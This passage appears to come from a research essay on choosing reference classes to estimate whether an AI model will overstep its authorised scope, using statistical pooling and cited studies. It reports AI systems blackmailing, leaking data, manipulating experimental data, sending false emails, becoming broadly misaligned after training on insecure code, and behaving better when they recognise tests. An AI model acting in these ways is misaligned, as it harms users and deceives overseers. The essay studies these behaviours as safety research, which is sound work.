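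The change of sign doesn't show that the relationship reversed. A correlation of +0.07 is practically zero, and with about twenty models in each group, correlations this far apart can arise by chance. Wang and colleagues also compared the first result with the one for all 40 models, and the interval for the change, from −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. Still, someone who had seen only the first 21 models would have been far too confident that capability predicts this kind of misbehaviour.

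Another result from the same study shows how easily small groups of models produce false patterns. Across the first seven models, scores on a test of recognising harmless behaviour in transcripts and scores on a test of not carrying out harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting that models better at one tended to be worse at the other. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

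Models in the same capability tier behaved very differently. Among models that scored well above average on the knowledge tests, some never blackmailed or leaked and others did so in 99% of their decisions. A tier is therefore a poor class for predicting blackmail, however many models it contains, because its average can be very precise and still be far from the rate of most of its members.

A model's developer was still associated with its safety after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a complete one, the developer's effect size was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.57 for resisting prompts designed to get past safety training. These figures changed only moderately when the researchers left out one developer at a time. Capability might add little information once the developer is known, because within single developers the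 correlation between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero. However, the comparison covered only seven developers, some with as few as three models each, and the knowledge tests may miss the abilities that matter for an agent.

The developer may have mattered here and not in the simulated market because developers deliberately train their models to refuse blackmail and harmful requests, and apply similar training across their products. In the market, about 65% of the misaligned emails were false statements, many of which may have come from poor record-keeping over a long task. Where the models' reasoning was available, it confirmed a misaligned intention in only 15% of flagged cases. Skill at keeping records could easily differ between a developer's small and large models. But neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different models and measures.

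### The same training on different bases

Our table treats a training method as one class, even when developers apply it to very different base models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows how much variation this can hide. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world after training on insecure code.

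Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They also ran it on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in average score between the two copies. A higher number means the insecure code did more damage.

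| Open model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven open models did not show the effect with either seed. In a class defined as "open models trained on insecure code", 2 of the 12 members would count as clearly affected, or about 17%, a figure that would be misleading for almost any particular model. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and both clearly affected models have more than 200 billion weights. Models that behaved better at the start also deteriorated more, even after adjusting for size.

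The three models that showed the effect with only one seed did not necessarily behave differently between seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, both runs moved in the same direction, but only one moved far enough to be statistically significant. When a property depends on crossing a threshold, models near the threshold can look inconsistent even when their underlying rates are similar. The same could happen in our example, where a single act outside the authorised scope changes how a model is counted.

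The results also depended on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the same set of sentence openings. This may be partly because some of the openings concern harm and safety, as the medical advice did. The length of training mattered too. With insecure code, misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

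The base model, the training data and the length of training are thus all relevant features, even among models trained by what looks like a single method. Anyone who cites a method's record in a safety argument should report all three for the models in that record and explain how the target model compares.

### Conditions of use

How a model is used can matter more than which model it is. In the radiology study, Wind and colleagues tested every model under six conditions. In one, the model saw only the question. In two others, it also received a short explanation that a clinician had written to support the correct answer, and one of these included an added distracting sentence. The other three supplied reference material found by a search, in different ways and amounts. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the results was associated with the condition and how much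 with the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen.

| Share of the variation | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident, risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Interaction of the two | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Remaining differences between models | 42% | 43% | 37% |

The condition outweighs the family on all three measures, but the two conditions with a clinician's explanation probably produce most of this result. The high-risk error rate was 2.6% and 3.5% in those two conditions, compared with 9.6% to 12.0% in the other four. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that, without those two conditions, the condition's share for high-risk errors would fall from 45% to less than 5%. The family would then probably matter more than the condition. Wind and colleagues describe the clinician's explanation as an upper limit on what good evidence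 could achieve, since nobody can supply it in practice without already knowing the answer.

Over 40% of the variation in high-risk errors (the last row) lay between models of the same family, which include both very small and very large models. Even under fixed conditions, a family is therefore too varied to give a precise estimate for one of its members.

Smaller changes in a task can have large effects too. In two of the tasks that Li, Fung and colleagues used, an agent had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. The models manipulated the data in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. These are only two tasks, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who had tested only the grant task would have seen little sign that the models often manipulated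 data in the journal task.

The competitors in the simulated market affected each other in a similar way. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. The rate at which a model sends misaligned emails in such a market therefore depends partly on which other agents are in it. Data from another model tested under the relevant conditions can be a better guide to a model's behavior than its own data from different conditions.

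### Choosing a class for the property in question

The most informative class depends on what we want to predict. Among small models, a shared recipe was little help in predicting which prompts would get past the safety training unless the models also shared a base, but it seemed to help much more in predicting how often prompts would get past it. A model's developer was a better predictor of whether it would avoid blackmail than its capability was. Size was important in predicting the damage done by insecure code, although it did not clearly help prediction in most of the other studies.

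None of the studies measured acting outside authorised scope in the way our example does. In the closest study, agents broke rules to reach a target, and the previous version of the same product was fairly informative. This suggests adding the target model's predecessor to our table before we spend much effort choosing between the existing rows. It would also help to know whether the twenty models with the target model's training method used similar data and trained for a similar length of time.

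It is hard to say how far the results from small models apply to frontier models. The study by Chang and colleagues is the only one here that separates the effect of a pretraining run from that of its recipe, and its largest models have a billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. For the same recipe, the extra likeness from sharing a run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. It did not disappear as the models grew, but these sizes cover too narrow a range for us to project the figure to a frontier model.

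Leading models also go through more extensive post-training. Chang and colleagues left out the original developers' final stage of reinforcement learning because it contained no safety data. Longer safety training might remove many of the weak points that a model inherits from its base, which would make models on the same base less alike. Or it might only make those weak points harder to find.

If Schreiber and Goldstein had tested only models below 30 billion weights, they would have found no sign of emergent misalignment from training on insecure code and might have concluded that such training was harmless. Failing to find a problem in small models is therefore weak evidence that large models don't have it. Finding a problem in small models is more useful, because it at least shows that the problem can occur and gives developers something to test for.

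Studies of leading models have the opposite weakness. They cover the systems people use, but each system normally comes from one pretraining run of one recipe, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run or the recipe is responsible for a result. Repeating a run takes a lot of computing even at modest sizes. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on a specialised chip. Repeating only the post-training takes far less. A developer could put one of its existing base models through the same safety training twice and compare the results with those for its other bases. This would show whether models on a shared base are as alike at the frontier as they are at a billion weights, but not how much of the likeness comes from the recipe.

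## Weighting several classes instead of choosing one

Choosing one reference class discards the records of all the others. We can instead combine several classes, weighting each by how much data it has and how closely its members resemble the target. The standard method is partial pooling, which we used earlier in a simple form to move the estimate for the target's base towards its tier's rate.

### Eighteen baseball players

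The best-known example comes from baseball. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the first 45 turns at bat in 1970 for each of 18 major-league players to predict each player's batting average (the share of turns that end in a hit) over the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the highest average after 45 turns, 0.400, while the 18 players together averaged 0.265.

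A player's own 45 turns are the closest reference class for the rest of his season, but there are not many of them. The 810 turns of all 18 players form a much larger class, but most of them belong to other men. Efron and Morris used both classes:

estimate = group average + *w* × (player's average − group average)

With *w* = 1 we would use only the player's own record, and with *w* = 0 we would predict 0.265 for everyone. The right value depends on how much of the variation between players is luck. If all 18 had been equally good, luck would have given their averages a standard deviation of about 0.066. Their actual standard deviation was 0.070, so most of the differences were probably luck. Efron and Morris's formula sets *w* at about 0.21, on a scale that gives every player's average the same sampling error.

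| Player | First 45 turns | Pooled estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Scott | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

The pooled estimate was closer than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players, and its total squared error was less than a third as large. In a later article for general readers, Efron and Morris (1977) explain that with three or more players, we can expect a method of this kind to beat the separate averages whatever the players' true abilities are. The statistician Charles Stein discovered this in the 1950s.

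Clemente was one of the three players for whom pooling did slightly worse. His record in other years had already shown he was an exceptional hitter, but the formula was the same for every player. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far an estimate could move from the player's own average. One limit gave Clemente 0.334 and reduced the total error by a further 10%. A tighter limit gave him 0.351, very close to the truth, but made the total error larger than with no limit.

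### Exchangeability

Treating Clemente like anyone else assumes that the players are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable for someone if swapping any two of them would change none of that person's probabilities. De Finetti, who made this idea central to his account of probability, proved that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if every case had the same unknown chance. Exchangeability depends on what a person knows, so someone who had seen only each player's first 45 turns at bat could regard the 18 players as exchangeable, but someone who had followed Clemente's career could not.

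When we pool the four models on the target's base towards its capability tier, we make two such judgements. The first is that nothing we know distinguishes the target from the other models on its base in a way that bears on overstepping. The second is that nothing we know distinguishes this base from the others in the tier. If we learned that the developer had removed hacking manuals from the pretraining data of this base alone, the second judgement would no longer hold. We could then pool this base only with others whose developers had done the same, or add the filtering to the statistical model as a separate feature.

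### How much should bases differ?

The four tested models on the target's base all stayed within scope, while 20% of the models in its tier did not. Earlier, we gave the tier's rate the weight of *λ* models. This follows from treating the base's rate *p* as a random draw from the rates of all the bases in the tier. Suppose that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with an average of 20%. Before we look at the four models, the density at *p* is proportional to

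*p*^(0.2*λ* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(0.8*λ* − 1)

Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^4, the probability of four clean models, gives another beta distribution, whose average is the estimate we used before:

0.2*λ* / (*λ* + 4)

The answer depends heavily on *λ*, and each value of *λ* implies something about how much bases differ.

| *λ* | Estimate after 0 of 4 | Standard deviation among bases | Bases with a rate below 5% | Bases with a rate above 50% |
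|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 23 points | 38% | 13% |
| 10 | 14% | 12 points | 7% | 2% |
| 50 | 19% | 6 points | almost none | almost none |

Someone who chooses *λ* = 2 therefore believes that bases differ widely and that more than a third of them are nearly free of the behaviour, so four clean models are good evidence that this base is one of the safe ones. With *λ* = 50, nearly all bases have rates between 10% and 32%, and four clean models are probably luck. A developer who proposes a value of *λ* should be willing to defend what it implies about bases.

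The upper limit on the base's rate varies much less. We can be 95% sure that the rate is below 27% with *λ* = 2, below 32% with *λ* = 10 and below 28% with *λ* = 50. The smaller weight gives a lower estimate but leaves more uncertainty, and the two effects nearly cancel. The limit was 53% when we used the four models alone. Pooling therefore reduces the limit considerably whichever *λ* we choose, but no *λ* in the table would support claiming that the rate is below, say, 10%.

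We also treated the tier's rate as exactly 20% in these figures, but its interval ran from 11% to 32%. With *λ* = 10, those endpoints would give estimates of 8% and 23%. We also counted the four models on the target's base twice, because they are among the tier's 60. Leaving them out of the tier raises its rate to 12 of 56 and the estimate from 14% to 15%. This correction is small here but is larger when the narrow class makes up much of the broad one.

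In principle, we can estimate *λ* by comparing bases, as Efron and Morris compared players. Suppose the tier's 60 models came from 15 bases, with four models on each. We would expect about nine bases to have no model that overstepped if *λ* is 2, about seven if it is 10 and about six if it is 50. But chance would typically move this count by about two in either direction. With 15 bases, we might be able to tell whether *λ* is closer to 2 or to 50, but not whether it is 10 or 50.

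When groups differ in size, each needs its own weight. Efron and Morris's second example uses blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had 29% more infections than expected for its residents' ages, but the standard error was 30 points because few people there had taken the test. Pooling reduced its excess to 3.5%, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. The city with the next-highest raw figure had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, and pooling left it at 19%. Ranking bases or developers by their raw rates would tend to put those with the fewest tested models at both the top and the bottom.

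### Separate terms for base, method and tier

The target also has a training method, whose record of 6 in 20 is worse than the tier's. To use all three features together, statisticians usually work with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These can take any value, so adding several effects never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%:

log-odds of overstepping = overall level + base term + method term + tier term

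Each base, method and tier has its own term, and we pool each kind separately. For example, we treat the base terms as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimate its standard deviation from the data. If bases hardly differ, that standard deviation will be small, which will pull all the base terms close to zero.

Pollock's formula for combining two classes is a version of this model without any pooling. The rate for all tested models is 10%, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. The log-odds are 1.35 higher for the target's method and 0.81 higher for its tier. Adding both differences gives −0.04, or 49%, as Pollock's formula did. But if the data justified keeping only half of each difference, we would get −1.12, or 25%. Pooling the four clean models on the target's base towards 25%, with *λ* = 10, would then lower the estimate to 18%.

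Pollock's formula calculates the method's difference and the tier's difference separately. If we leave the base aside and fit both terms together, still without pooling, the fit takes account of the four tested models that have both features and gives an estimate of 61% for that combination. The estimate is the same whether all four overstepped or none did, because the fit uses only the class totals and the number of models in each cell, which were the same in our two earlier tables.

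To account for the difference between those tables, we need to add a term for the combination of method and tier. We would have only four models to estimate it from, so it needs pooling too. If we pool the combination's own record towards 61% with *λ* = 10, the estimate is 72% if all four overstepped and 44% if none did. Pooling is more sensible than ignoring the four models or relying on them completely, though the two estimates are still far apart.

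The greater difficulty is the small number of groups. If two hundred models fall into only three capability tiers, our estimate of how much tiers differ rests on three numbers. The second column of the next table gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of the group rates, as a multiple of the one we observe, on the generous assumption that we know each group's rate exactly. The third column, from a formula in Efron and Morris, gives the average benefit of pooling as a share of the benefit we would get if we knew the true standard deviation.

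| Number of groups | True spread as a multiple of observed spread | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 75% |
| 18 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 89% |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 93% |

The formula assumes that we know the average of the groups. If we have to estimate it too, Stein's result guarantees a benefit only when there are at least four groups. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* says there are still good reasons to use separate estimates in small problems, although pooling has become necessary in large ones. A model with terms for bases, methods and tiers can involve both, because it may have dozens of bases but only three or four tiers.

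Testing more models in the same three tiers would hardly help, because each extra model improves our estimate for its tier but doesn't add a tier. The usual remedy is to take a plausible range for the standard deviation from outside the data, for instance from studies of other behaviours. This prevents absurd results, but the answer then depends partly on which studies we judge relevant.

### How many models is a class worth?

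A class can also contain less evidence than its size suggests because its members resemble each other. Suppose we average the results of *n* models. If each result has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For independent models it would be *v*/*n*. The *n* related models are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective number:

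effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between any two of the 20 models that share the target's training method is 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. The standard error of the 30% rate rises from 10 percentage points to 27, so we know very little about how often the method produces a model that oversteps. More models of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 3.3.

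How much evidence a class provides depends on both the number of models and how they are distributed across base models. If only models on the same base were correlated, at 0.3, the 60 models in the tier would count as about 32 independent models if they came from 15 bases with four models each, but only about nine if they came from three bases with 20 each. A safety argument that cites a class of 60 models should therefore also report how many bases they came from.

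The same correlation that makes a group weak evidence about models in general makes it strong evidence about another member of the group. With *λ* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*, the weight that partial pooling gives to a group's own record is

*n*/(*n* + *λ*) = *ρ* × effective number

For 20 models with a correlation of 0.3, this weight is about 0.9. Suppose all 20 were built on one base. They would count as only three models if we wanted to know how often their training method leads to overstepping on other bases. But to judge a 21st model on the same base, we would give their record 90% of the weight and the wider class 10%.

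The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, but two models that share both a base and post-training will usually be more alike than two that share only the base. It also requires a correlation for the behaviour in question, and one measured for a different behaviour may not hold. The small models in the study by Chang and colleagues had such similar overall failure rates that 20 models on one base would count as little more than one.

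### A test on public models

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested whether knowing a model's ancestry helps to predict its performance. They used results for up to 2,934 models on about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of these models were fine-tuned versions of others, and some were mergers, which combine the weights of two or more models.

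The simplest method, lineage averaging, predicts that a model will do as well on each question as its close relatives did on average. The more elaborate method describes each model and each question by a list of numbers and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two lists. It fits the lists to known results, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the lists of a parent and its child. Much like partial pooling, the penalty draws related models together but lets a model differ from its parents if its own results are different enough. Tamura and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on a separate set of models.

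They also tried a small neural network that used the model's architecture, type and size instead of its ancestry. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores.

| Method | Descendants of one base (18 test models) | All kinds of models (200 test models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry combined with patterns of results | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
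| Architecture, type and size | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The combined method's large advantage in the first column is uncertain because it rests on 18 models, all descended from Qwen 2.5-7B. With so few models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89, and the interval for 0.367 runs from about −0.12 to 0.71. In the second column, which is based on 200 models, the combined method has a small advantage over simple averaging. That column is still good evidence that ancestry matters, because both methods that used ancestry did about twice as well as the network that did not.

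The usefulness of ancestry also depended on the skill being tested. Among the descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, simple averaging had a correlation of 0.612 on a test of reasoning about long stories, but only 0.175 on a test of following precise instructions, where the combined method reached 0.702. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change how well a model follows instructions more than they change its specialised knowledge. Staying within authorised scope seems closer to following instructions than to knowing facts, so a parent's record may predict it especially poorly.

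None of the six benchmarks measured safety, and a high correlation shows only that the predictions rank models well. A method could rank models perfectly by how often they overstep and still predict only a tenth of each model's true rate. The combined method also treats every parent-child link alike, whether the developer adjusted the model slightly or retrained it extensively. To learn whether ancestry predicts overstepping, someone would have to repeat the experiment with safety test results and score the predicted rates as well as the rankings.

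### Prediction at scale

Roth and Tolbert's claim that prediction at scale eases the reference class problem rests partly on multicalibration, a method that computer scientists introduced in 2018. A set of predictions is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is at least approximately calibrated in each class.

We can achieve this by correcting one class at a time. We again start by giving each of our 200 models a 10% chance of overstepping. As we saw, that is too low for the tier, so we add 10 points to each of its 60 members. The predictions for the 20 models with the target's training method, four of which are in the tier, now add up to 2.4, but six of those models overstepped, so we add 18 points to each of the 20. This makes the total for all 200 models too high, so we correct that and repeat the cycle. Every correction reduces the total squared error, and the predictions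 eventually settle at values that make all three totals right. A model with both features then has a predicted chance of 42%.

But the joint log-odds fit also matched all three totals, and it gave 61% for the same combination. Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated for the three classes, yet they differ by 19 percentage points for the kind of model we want to judge. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) acknowledge in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that multicalibrated predictions are not unique in general.

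The Reconcile algorithm resolves disagreements between two forecasters by finding a large group of cases they dispute, correcting whichever forecaster is wrong about that group, and then looking for another such group. Each correction reduces that forecaster's squared error, so the process must end, and the two forecasters then agree closely about nearly all cases.

This method needs a lot of data, though the amount doesn't depend on how many features we record for each case. Roth and Tolbert consider two forecasters who start with reasonably accurate predictions. To agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, the two would need data on up to about 34,000 cases. By the same rough formula, 200 cases would only bring them within 22 points on 78% of cases, and 40 cases within 34 points on 66%. Our forecasts of 42% and 61% are already closer than that. A few dozen frontier models are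 therefore far too few, especially as the method assumes independent cases and many of these models are related.

Even with enough data, the process guarantees agreement but not truth. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God has secretly chosen which half of the days will have rain. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of past weather.

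Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, one of the few people about whom two reconciled forecasters still disagree. The forecasters' agreement about almost everyone else does little to help Kasey. Roth and colleagues reply that because such people are rare, we can give each of them extra attention, such as review by a panel of experts. That is sensible advice for a new frontier model too. They also suggest using whichever forecast is more favourable to Kasey, but this works much less well for an AI model, because other people would bear the harm if the favourable forecast were wrong.

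Multicalibration is more promising for situations than for models, because a developer can collect tens of thousands of graded tasks from a single model. The developer could use them to make predictions calibrated for tasks that involve deleting files, tasks with human approval, and tasks with both. These predictions would still apply only to that model and to the kinds of task collected.

Buchholz's argument that some deep neural networks escape the trade-off between narrow and reliable classes also depends on scale. Very flexible models usually overfit, but as some large networks become more flexible, their error on new cases falls, then rises until they can fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. One explanation is that the usual training procedure favours simple solutions, so the network gives little weight to irrelevant features. Buchholz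 compares this to finding a class that is both narrow and homogeneous.

This approach works best when each case has more recorded features than there are cases. Frontier models meet that condition, since there are only a few dozen and we could record thousands of test scores for each. But Buchholz's examples usually have many cases, even if they have more features. Buchholz also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a new frontier model often comes from a recipe nobody has used before. The neural network in the leaderboard study was trained on over 2,500 models and still predicted worse than a simple average of relatives. This result shows that thousands of cases are not enough if the features are poor, but it isn't a fair test of Buchholz's argument, because the network was small and used only three features to describe each model.

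### Who chooses the groups?

Someone has to choose the groups before partial pooling can be used. With *λ* = 10, the four clean models on the target's base give an estimate of 14% if we pool them towards the tier, 7% if we pool them towards all tested models, and 21% if we pool them towards the models with the same training method. A critic can fairly object that instead of choosing which class to use, we now have to choose which class to pool towards.

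The new question matters less than the old one, though. The four original records ranged from 0% to 30%, while the three pooled estimates range from 7% to 21%. With 40 clean models on the base, the estimates would range only from 2% to 6%. The choice of wider class becomes unimportant as data from close relatives accumulate, but with only four such models the objection is still strong.

Stein's result doesn't answer the critic, even though pooling reduces the expected total error whichever groups we choose. To show why, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss an example in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, pooling lowers that figure towards the overall average of about 27%. If the statistician instead records that 60% are domestic, pooling lowers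 that figure too, so the two estimates add up to less than 100%. Pooling reduces the expected total error across all 19 quantities either way, although the benefit is small unless the true values are close together.

Stein's result also concerns the total error across several problems. Vassend and colleagues contrast Ms. Multi-Tasker, who wants the smallest total, with Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who cares about each problem separately. The result gives only Ms. Multi-Tasker a reason to pool. A regulator responsible for every model in a tier is in her position, while a developer judging one target is closer to Mr. One-at-a-Timer's. For a single unusual player in the baseball example, the expected squared error from pooling could be as much as 4.6 times the error from using his own average. A developer therefore needs a reason to think that the other models are informative about the target, and the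 judgement of exchangeability is meant to provide that reason.

Medical researchers face a similar decision when they compare patients on a new treatment with past patients, known as historical controls. This saves time and money but can be badly misleading. Sacks et al. (1982), in *Randomized Versus Historical Controls*, examined studies of six treatments. Only 10 of 50 randomised trials found the treatment effective, compared with 44 of 56 trials that used historical controls. The difference is probably too large to be explained by small randomised trials missing real benefits.

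Adjusting for known differences between the patients did not remove the problem. Of the 24 historical comparisons that matched patients or adjusted for factors affecting their prospects, 21 still found the treatment effective. Testing Treatments' *Comparing apparently similar groups of patients* (2011) notes that such adjustments work only if researchers have recorded the relevant features, which they rarely have. Likewise, terms for base, method and tier cannot correct for an undisclosed difference in training data.

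In 1976 the medical statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that past patients should meet before researchers combine them with the control group of a new trial. These conditions can be adapted fairly easily to AI models.

| Pocock's condition for past patients | Counterpart for other models |
|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined standard treatment | They had the same post-training, including its data and length |
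| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | Testers selected them recently and by the same criteria |
| Researchers assessed their outcomes in the same way | They took the same tests under the same conditions, with the same scoring |
| Their important characteristics were similar | They have a similar base, size and level of ability |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same team tested them |
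| There is no other reason to expect different results | Nothing else is known that would make them behave differently |

These conditions help with the critic's objection because an outsider can check most of them without knowing which models overstepped. A developer who had to apply them before seeing the results could not choose classes for their good records. Pocock also combined data from past patients with data from current patients randomly assigned to the standard treatment, and allowed for an unknown difference between the two groups. The nearest equivalent for AI is to run at least some tests on the target model and supplement them with results from other models.

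None of our classes clearly meets all six conditions. All 200 models took the same set of tests, which satisfies the third condition. But the models in the tier differ in training method, and we don't know whether those that share the target's method also had the same training data. The four models on the target's base may have had quite different post-training. The HTA Glossary's entry *historical control*, written for people who evaluate medical treatments, allows a less demanding case, in which the outcomes of the standard treatment are well known and vary little. For us, that would require strong evidence for a large *λ*, which 15 bases would not provide.

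Rejecting every class that fails one of these conditions leaves less evidence, which can make a model appear safer if its developer reports only the estimate. In our example, if we reject the tier and keep the four models on the target's base, the estimate falls from 14% to 0%, but the upper limit rises from 32% to 53%.

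## What to do with a model in service when the classes disagree

A developer can often decide what to do with a model in service without settling which reference class is right. In our example, a model fails if it acts outside its authorised scope. Suppose that retesting the target costs 1 unit and that leaving a failing model in service costs 20. If the probability that the target is a failing model is *p*, leaving it alone has an expected cost of 20*p*. Retesting costs 1, assuming that it always reveals a failing model and that the developer can then fix the model at no further cost. Retesting is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 5%. If leaving a failing model in service costs only 4, the threshold is 25%.

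| Basis of the estimate | Chance of failure | If a failure costs 20 | If a failure costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base, four models alone | 0% | Leave | Leave |
| All tested models | 10% | Retest | Leave |
| Same base, pooled towards the tier | 14% | Retest | Leave |
| Same capability tier | 20% | Retest | Leave |
| Same training method | 30% | Retest | Retest |
| Method and tier, by Pollock's formula | 49% | Retest | Retest |

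When a failure counts as a loss of 20, the classes give different estimates of the target's chance of failure, but nearly all of them lead to the same decision. The only estimate below the threshold is the 0% from four clean models, and those four are compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. If we pool the base towards the tier with *λ* = 10, it would take 31 models, all clean, to bring the estimate below 5%.

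When a failure counts as a loss of 4, the rates for the tier and the training method fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but both are close to it, so a wrong choice does little harm. If the true chance is 30% and the developer leaves the target alone, the expected loss is 1.2 instead of 1. If the true chance is 20% and the developer retests, the loss is 1 instead of 0.8. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely to be right could reduce the expected loss by only 0.1 by finding out which one is, so a long investigation into the choice of class would not be worthwhile. The choice would matter more with Pollock's 49%, because the expected loss from leaving the target alone would then be nearly twice the loss from retesting.

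These thresholds depend on the quality of the retest. If it detects only half of failing models, it prevents only half of the expected loss, and the thresholds double to 10% and 50%. The rate for all tested models then equals the lower threshold, and even Pollock's 49% is just below the higher one. A retest could miss failing models if they recognise tests and behave better in them. The developer would then have less reason to pay for the retest and more reason to consider other measures, such as restricting what the model may do.

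### Deciding with a range

Kyburg's rules give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and for our target that range was 0% to 60%. The decision is easy when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the loss from a failure is 20, the threshold is 5%. The ranges for the training method, the tier and all tested models each start above that, so anyone who accepts one of them should retest.

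If the range includes the threshold, comparing expected losses doesn't settle which option to choose. Isaac Levi, Kyburg's opponent in the dispute about Petersen, held that both options are then permissible by that standard, and that a person may choose between them on other grounds, such as the worst that could happen. A very cautious person would look only at the top of the range and retest whenever it exceeds the threshold. This is sensible for a cheap test, since a wide range is a good reason to collect more data. It would be a poor rule for withdrawing models from service, because every new model with few close relatives has a wide range.

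A less extreme rule compares the largest loss that each choice could cause relative to the better choice. Suppose the range runs from *a* to *b* and a failure costs *F*. Retesting is most wasteful if the true chance is *a*, when it costs 1 − *Fa* more than doing nothing. Doing nothing is most harmful if the true chance is *b*, when it costs *Fb* − 1 more than retesting. The second loss is larger when

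(*a* + *b*)/2 > 1/*F*

so for a range that includes the threshold, we retest if its midpoint is above it. Kyburg's 0% to 60% has a midpoint of 30%, which justifies a retest at either cost. The tier's interval, 11% to 32%, has a midpoint just under 22%, so we would leave the target alone if a failure cost 4.

The midpoint rule doesn't account for where in the range the true rate is likely to be, which was also Wallmann's complaint about Kyburg. Four clean models are some evidence that the rate is in the lower part of the range from 0% to 60%, but the rule still gives 30%. A pooled estimate is probably better when there is enough information to justify one.

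### Believing the worst class

Another cautious policy is to act on whichever class has the highest failure rate. It is simple, and it prevents a developer from using a clean record in one class to excuse failures in another. But a small class can have a high failure rate by chance, and the more classes we look at, the more likely we are to find one that does.

Suppose there are ten independent classes of five models each, and the true failure rate in all of them is 10%. The chance that at least two of the five models in a given class fail is

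1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8.1%

When the true failure rate is 10% in all ten classes, the chance that at least one class shows a rate of 40% or more is 1 − 0.919¹⁰, or about 57%. Someone who relies on the worst class would then put the failure rate at least four times too high. On average, the worst class will show a rate of 33%. With 50 models in each class, that average falls to 17%, which is still too high but much less misleading.

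The rule also discourages developers from examining more classes, because a developer who examines twenty will usually find a worse one than a developer who examines two, even if their models are equally safe. Partial pooling reduces this problem. If we pool a class with two failures among five models towards the general rate of 10%, with *λ* = 10, the estimate is 20% instead of 40%.

In our example, the worst class is the one defined by the target's training method, in which 6 of 20 models overstepped. If each model had an independent 10% chance of overstepping, six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Even the worst of four classes would rarely have a record this bad, so it deserves more attention than two failures among five. The evidence is much weaker if several of the six were built on the same base model.

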